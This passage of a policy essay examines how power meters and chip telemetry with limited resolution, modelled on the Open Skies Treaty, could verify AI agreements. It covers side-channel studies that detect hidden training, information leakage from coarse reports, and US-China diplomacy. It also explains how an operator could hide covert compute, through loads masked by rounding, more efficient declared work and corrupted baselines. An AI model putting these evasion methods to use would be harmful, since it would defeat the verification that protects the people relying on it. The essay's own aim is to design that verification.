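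Instruments closer to the chips can recognise training without this rhythm. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. From five seconds of data, their program distinguished training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Because most of the AI signal lay below about 20,000 cycles a second, reducing the number of readings 256-fold barely changed the results, and a host that negotiated such a reduction would have gained very little.

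*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips record about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. It sampled them once a second on nine types of chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used an outside probe on one chip, and tested whether a program could recognise departures from declared work.

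| Study | What it measured | Readings a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 10 million | 97 per cent accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | The same, reduced 256-fold | About 39,000 | Almost unchanged |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | About 200,000 | Flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training periods |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine measurements from each chip | 1 | 98.2 per cent accuracy |
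| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | 2 or more | Detected nearly all training runs |
| Kimpson and colleagues | The same | 1 | Detected 33 per cent |
| Kimpson and colleagues | The same | 0.5 | No better than chance |

Deliberate disguise lowers some of these rates. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because they come from different tests and the site data are simulated.

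One reading a second was enough at the chip level, where Rahman and Tajdari had several kinds of measurement for each chip, but too few at the site level, where the meter recorded only total power. A limit of one reading a second would therefore mean little until the parties agreed where to measure and what to include.

The programs in these studies recognise a type of work without access to a model or its data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite other experiments that used physical traces to recover the design of AI models and even their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also cite experiments that reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model had processed it. A host would want to know the sampling rate at which such attacks fail, which may differ from the rate at which inspectors can no longer recognise training.

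### An example with 100 megawatts

In a hypothetical example, a site with a maximum load of 100 megawatts reports its mean power every hour, rounded to the nearest 5 megawatts.

Each report has one of 21 values, from 0 to 100, so it can carry at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A day of reports carries at most about 105 bits, while a meter that took a thousand 16-bit readings a second would produce about 1.4 billion.

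The hourly limit protects large secrets very well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. If a spy at the site tried to send the file by varying the power use, it would take about 200 million years at 105 bits a day.

Coarse data can still reveal a simple secret. If reported power use rises from 40 to 80 megawatts one afternoon and stays there, a rival may guess from just two reports that a large training run has started, and estimate when the next model will appear. The parties could release the reports a month late, which would make them less useful to the rival but would also delay any warning of a violation.

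Rounding can also hide a violation. Suppose the operator adds a secret load of 2 megawatts, enough for roughly 2,000 H100s. If the rest of the facility draws 61 megawatts, the reported figure rises from 60 to 65, but if it draws 58, the report is 60 either way. When the rest of the load is equally likely to fall anywhere within a 5-megawatt step, the extra 2 megawatts change a single report in 40 per cent of cases.

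Averaging repeated reports recovers much of the detail lost to rounding. Suppose a facility reports its load hourly for thirty days, giving 720 independent readings with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The uncertainty in the monthly mean is then 10 ÷ √720, or about 0.4 megawatts. Rounding adds very little to this, because the errors in both directions mostly cancel. A secret load of 2 megawatts would be about five times the uncertainty.

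Averaging works here because the load varies. If it were exactly 58 megawatts all month, every report would be 60 with or without the secret load. Real loads also probably follow daily patterns, so 720 readings contain less information than the calculation assumes. If they were worth 30 independent readings, one for each day, the uncertainty would be about 1.8 megawatts and the secret load would be hard to detect. To control what the other side can learn over time, the parties would have to limit the number of reports as well as round them, much as the treaty limits the number of flights.

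An accurate mean helps inspectors only if they know how much power the declared work should use. A mean of 62 megawatts is suspicious if the declared work needs 60, but not if it needs 62. Wasil and colleagues warned that coarse energy data might reveal only large violations, but finer data will not solve this problem if nobody knows how much energy to expect.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing an operator could still do even if a perfect meter recorded total energy use. The energy a chip needs for each operation depends on things the operator controls, such as number format and voltage. An operator could therefore run the declared work more efficiently than inspectors expect and use the saved energy for hidden work.

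On Nvidia A100 chips, inspectors could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machines' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. The researchers found that at least 0.41 times the capacity could be hidden in practice. Giving inspectors additional rights, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the worst case to 0.059. The rounding in the example adds an error of at most 2.5 per cent of the site's maximum power. Without the additional rights, that error would matter little to inspectors, because their uncertainty about the declared work is far greater.

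Inspectors could instead record a baseline at the site while it runs only declared work. Kimpson recorded one chip's current during declared work, including idle time, and set a program to flag readings unlike that recording. The program detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of tests, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The result depended on a complete and honest baseline. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the program was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. When the baseline included training, the program could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work.

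### Which rules coarse data could verify

A limit on detail can work only if what inspectors must verify is coarser than what the host must hide. The treaty's negotiators could choose a limit between the size of a tank and the width of its antenna. Whether a similar limit is possible at an AI facility depends on the rule being verified.

#### A limit on chips

To check a limit on the number of chips, inspectors need a total every few months. They cannot learn from the total how a model is designed, who uses it or what work was done on a particular day, so the condition holds unless the number of chips is itself secret.

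The rounding has to be finer than the smallest violation that matters. If each site rounds its count to the nearest 5,000, it can hold almost 2,500 more chips than it reports. Twenty sites could hide almost 50,000. The parties could require every site to round up, or let inspectors add the exact counts and report only whether the total exceeds the limit.

#### A pause on large training runs

Hourly power reports would not be enough to verify a pause on large training runs. A rise in power might come from training or from more customers, and averaging over an hour removes the short-term pattern that could distinguish them. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that inspectors would need at least two readings a second, or 7,200 for every hourly report.

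The host might not want to hand over so much detail. A meter could instead analyse the readings on site, erase them and report only whether it had found a pattern typical of training. One yes-or-no answer every five minutes would be 288 bits a day. That is more data than the hourly reports would contain, but it would concern only the question the inspectors need to answer. Since a pause forbids large training runs, the host could not claim that the start of one was a legitimate secret.

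The result from a single five-minute period would not be reliable. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period, a compliant site would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results of many periods, which brought the rate down to about 0.1 per cent for a whole day.

Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of requests, may also have a regular rhythm. The host would have to explain it, and the explanation might reveal more than the power readings did. If the pause allowed small training runs, the meter would detect them too, but their rhythm alone would not show how large they were. Coarse data could therefore support a pause only with other evidence about the size of the runs and the work that triggered each alarm.

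#### A ban on a kind of training

Wasil and colleagues mention rules that would require or forbid particular training data or algorithms. Such rules don't meet the condition, because inspectors would have to verify the same details that the developer wants to hide. Two training runs of the same size on the same chips might use almost the same amount of power even if one used chemistry papers and the other novels.

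The parties would need a different kind of protection to solve this, because making the power data finer or coarser would not help. They could use a secure facility where a program examines the training data and reports to inspectors only whether the developer broke the rule. The data would keep its full detail, but fewer people would have access to it.

### Calibrating and certifying a meter jointly

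If the parties agreed on a limit for power meters, they would need to specify the filter, the averaging period, the rounding and the place of measurement as well as the sampling rate. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough only because the meter had no filter to remove fast changes before sampling. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of training rhythms.

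The parties could test a meter with a version of the treaty's calibration target that uses periods of time instead of bars. They would connect the meter to a bank of electric heaters and switch some of them on and off at equal intervals, gradually shortening the intervals. The meter's resolution would be the shortest interval at which examiners could still tell "on" from "off". The parties would also have to agree on how much the power changes, as the Open Skies members agreed on contrast, because a larger change remains visible at shorter intervals. Using heaters would keep the owner's computers out of the test.

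The owner would need the test to confirm that the meter could not record details finer than the limit, and the inspectors would need it to confirm that the meter recorded everything the agreement entitled them to.

The stage at which the data is made coarse also matters. If the meter stores fine readings and software rounds them, someone might later turn the rounding off. The Open Skies members excluded some digital cameras because inspectors could not verify that a similar feature was disabled. For hourly reports, a physical filter that acts before the meter takes its readings would protect the owner better. To monitor a pause on training, the meter would have to analyze fine readings, so both sides would have to check that it erased them afterwards.

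The averaging periods should not overlap. If a meter reported the past hour's mean every minute, inspectors could subtract one report from the next and recover minute-to-minute changes, unless the rounding was coarse enough to hide them.

Baker and colleagues borrow several safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would read the meters' records on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of meters for unauthorised functions. Sealed cases would show whether anyone had tampered with the equipment.

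The network monitor described by Cankaya and colleagues uses an optical splitter to give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator can then confirm that only the agreed hashes were sent, without trusting a processor that the other side built. A power meter could use the same arrangement to give the owner a copy of every report, as the treaty gives the observed party a copy of the pictures.

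After these tests, the parties would still have to try the meter at the working site, including on a training run that both sides knew about. In Kimpson's experiment, a program with a good baseline flagged every five-second period of known training, while one with a faulty baseline flagged only 0.17 per cent. But the test did not reveal every baseline that contained training, so inspectors would also need to supervise the recording of the baseline.

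A new type of chip or a new kind of declared work could require another baseline, much as a new film requires a new minimum height for an Open Skies camera. AI sites may change more often than the aircraft did. Colossus 2 at least quadrupled its number of processors in roughly eight months, so inspectors there might have had to repeat the calibration several times in the first year.

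## Whether secretive states would accept such limits

A government could agree that a coarse power meter works as its makers claim and still refuse to allow one in a building that holds secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Lamberth and Scharre (2023), describe a trade-off in which the openness that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit in an arms race or a war. A limit on sensor detail is meant to provide that proof while revealing less.

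No published work appears to test the Open Skies Treaty as a model for monitoring AI facilities. The closest argument, in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), draws on the history of nuclear test bans and biological weapons talks but not on Open Skies. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, considers arms control inspections more generally and concludes that past systems would not suffice for AI. Any argument from the treaty's terms about whether secretive states would accept similar limits for AI is therefore an inference.

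### The case for acceptance

Most of the treaty's protections for the observed party have an equivalent for a power meter.

| Open Skies | Power meter at an AI site | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A resolution limit in the treaty | A fixed averaging period and rounding | A rival can combine many readings |
| The same limit for every member | The same rules for every large site | A country with more sites exposes more |
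| Inspection by the observed party | The host takes sample meters apart | Experts may miss a hidden function |
| The taxi option | The host supplies the meter | Inspectors may suspect tampering |
| A copy of the images | A copy of every report | The host cannot control later use |

Daley expects a state to judge any request for access by the worst that could happen, including what a rival might work out later with better tools. An agreed limit lets the government's own engineers estimate that worst case before it signs. For the example 100-megawatt site, they would estimate about 105 bits a day. They could hardly set a useful upper bound for an unrestricted instrument.

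Daley also argues that the host should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore whatever else they learn. He calls this requirement filterability. Open Skies met much of it through shared copies and the joint erasure of raw files, but the observed party could not check what happened to the pictures once they reached an intelligence agency. Daley doubts that anyone can yet meet the full requirement against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is much easier than protecting a whole monitoring system.

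A numerical limit also gives negotiators something definite to bargain over, though they may still fail to agree. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections that settled such doubts would also have given each side a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

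The Open Skies negotiators did agree on resolution limits, but in a much friendlier period. In the treaty's preamble, the parties welcomed events that had "transformed the security situation from Vancouver to Vladivostok". Relations between Washington and Beijing have undergone no such change.

### Secrets in software

A blurred photograph can hide the small details of a tank, but an AI developer's main secrets are its software and methods. Daley writes that inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are calculating, to find out whether a training run stayed below an agreed size. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

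Daley uses a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Missile silos are large and fixed, and other states can recognise them from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres fall between the two, because they are as conspicuous as silos but one building may serve ordinary customers, researchers and the armed forces.

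Coarse instruments partly address this objection because they need no access to the software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an even narrower check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation.

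A rival can infer a lot from how busy the chips are. Daley warns that a series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records may show how reliable a country's computers are. Analysts could combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers.

A limit on detail would therefore protect a model and its training methods much better than the timing and scale of a national programme. That might satisfy a laboratory, but a defence ministry that regards the timing as the greater secret could insist on long delays before the other side saw any data. Those delays would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to give early warning.

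### Inspectors in the building

A meter might stay in a data centre for years, and people would have to install, read and repair it, whereas an Open Skies aircraft passed over a base in minutes and its crew did not go inside. A visiting engineer could read the labels on equipment, plant a listening device or recruit an employee as a spy, and making the meter's readings coarser would not prevent any of this.

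The parties could reduce the risk by putting the meter where the site connects to the grid, well away from the computers. The host could install it while inspectors watched, and the inspectors could do their closest examination before any chips arrived. But a meter for the whole site gives weaker evidence than sensors beside the chips, so this arrangement would protect the host's secrets better but leave the inspectors somewhat less confident.

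Better technology should eventually reduce the need for visits. Scher and Thiergart argue that, for now, physical inspections can often replace devices that do not yet exist. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more inspectors inside the building than one signed in ten years, so this objection is most serious at the start. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the monitoring devices and share secure computers for analysing sensitive records, but much of this equipment still has to be designed and built.

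The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But they would need to install special hardware in the data centres, which a state would have to be willing to allow.

Secretive states' willingness to accept such limits may depend more on fear of AI than on the design of the meter. Wasil and colleagues expect it to vary with international tension, distrust and how worried a government is about advanced AI. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can lead rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. The failed Moscow coup of 1991 had a comparable effect on the Open Skies talks.

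### Limits that fall behind the technology

The Open Skies members took four years to agree on rules for digital cameras. If AI developers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year over the same period, a training run of the permitted size could by the end produce a model that would have needed 16 times as much computing at the start.

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run if it uses more computing power to answer a question. He would therefore treat the size of a training run as a temporary warning sign and expect the parties to change what they monitor.

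If limits were revised slowly, an outdated limit on training might allow dangerous work, while an outdated limit on the meter would first hurt the inspectors, who could not demand finer readings for new kinds of chip. The host might accept the meter for this reason, since nobody could make its readings finer without the host's consent. But the host could also be hurt if new methods of analysis extracted more information from the same readings. It would then want coarser readings, and the inspectors could block the change.

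Daley recommends short cycles of joint testing, which could begin unofficially before the governments negotiate. He bases this partly on the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and trying out methods for verifying a complete ban on nuclear tests. He thinks two decades would be too slow for AI. The parties could also give each limit an expiry date, so that one state could not preserve an old limit forever by objecting to a new one. But either side could then end the monitoring by refusing to renew the limit.

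AMC Insights proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger a challenge to the state concerned. It says that states have historically not demanded challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the suspected state. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make the accusation, but a secretive state would probably find this harder to accept than a request it could dispute.

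### Data that helps a rival

The United States accused Russia of using Open Skies images to choose targets, and a state that metered another's AI sites could face a similar accusation. The locations of the largest data centres are already public, but power readings could also show which of them was busiest, and therefore where and when sabotage would do the most damage. Detailed records of how chips were connected could help a competitor copy a successful design.

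The parties could reduce these dangers by sharing data less widely than the Open Skies members did. In Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, a technical secretariat run by both sides receives narrowly defined records, compares them with the chip inventories and asks for access if something looks wrong. The secretariat could tell the two governments only whether a site had complied.

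This would give up one of Open Skies' strengths. Both sides held the same pictures, so each could check the other's accusations. A government that received only a verdict would have to rely on the secretariat's staff. If it did not trust them, it would probably ask for the underlying data.

A party could also leave an AI agreement quickly and keep everything it had learned from the meters. The United States left Open Skies six months after giving notice, as Frank recounts in *An Open Question* (2020). A limit on detail offers protection because it also restricts what a former partner can use.

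### Who would have to agree

An agreement on the most advanced AI would need the United States and China. China never joined Open Skies, and the United States and Russia both left it.

In the United States, some opponents of an agreement doubt that China would comply at all. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It says American law would more or less force American companies to obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. It adds that China wants controls because it is behind in developing leading models. Limiting the detail of monitoring data would not answer this argument and may strengthen it, because coarser data leave more room to cheat.

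People on each side believe that the other wants to talk about AI because it is behind. Before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

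Daley argues that a state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival about the next model. Such a state would refuse a coarse meter as readily as a fine one. Warning is attractive only if both governments expect to keep developing AI and neither expects to win outright.

Even a willing government would face opposition at home. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use those doubts to demand more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. During the debate on a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces it would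 leave. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly present every small load hidden by rounding as a way to cheat.

Companies would have to carry out much of any agreement, and they have different secrets. A cloud provider may want to hide who its customers are, while a laboratory wants to hide how it trains its models. Belfield expects international rules to concern only five to ten of the largest companies, which would at least keep the number of negotiations small.

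Some of these companies already work with the US government. Bessent said in May that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their increasingly powerful models. But a company can let outsiders test a finished model without showing them how it made the model or how many chips it used. A company that allows such tests might therefore still refuse a meter that a rival government could read. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot programmes, which would test companies' willingness before a treaty depended on it.

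### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. In them, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions verification. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it the AI dialogue.

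The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the US-China channel for AI incidents or what information each side would share. Technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how they protected sensitive information. The negotiators face a small version of the Open Skies problem, since they must decide how much detail a useful warning needs.

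In November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would show each government how the other tests its models, but not whether it tests all of them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,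 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The United States could use these restrictions in bargaining. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it could replace some broad bans with narrower rules. Belfield proposes allowing only countries with internationally certified regulation to import the most advanced chips.

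If coarse readings alone do not persuade a government to accept monitoring, access to chips might, much as the chance to fly over the United States helped to persuade Moscow. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Access to foreign chips will matter less to China the more it succeeds.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries begin their dialogue with regular exchanges between technical experts instead of bargaining. Limits on AI might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. A joint test of a power meter on electric heaters could fit into such an exchange, since neither government would have to open a data centre. It would also give their experts practice in agreeing on a measurement, as the trial flights did for Open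 Skies members.

### Where a limit on detail would matter

A limit on detail should have little effect on a state's decision when its rival can already see most of what it needs. The blog Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, which it calls a "coarse agreement". Satellites can follow most large construction projects without anyone's consent, so a government would give up few secrets by signing. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) makes a similar case for rules on open-weight models. Developers publish these models for others to download, so much of the evidence would be public from the start.

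Limiting sensor resolution should also have little effect when coarse data could not verify the rule. The Shenzhen understanding, for example, concerns whether a person approves a strike. That depends on military orders and software, which a building's electricity use would not reveal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on dangerous research. To verify it, inspectors would need to know what researchers were working on, which is what a laboratory most wants to hide. The paper also proposes limiting the size of training runs, which meters could help verify.

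The effect would probably be greatest for an agreement like Daley's, in which both countries keep developing AI but declare their largest training runs in advance. Inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centres, since satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. Much of that evidence could come from chip counts and power readings, which reveal little about a developer's methods. A government that wanted warning of the other country's training runs but feared the inspectors might accept a meter that erased its readings and reported only whether it had detected a large training run, but refuse one that stored every reading.
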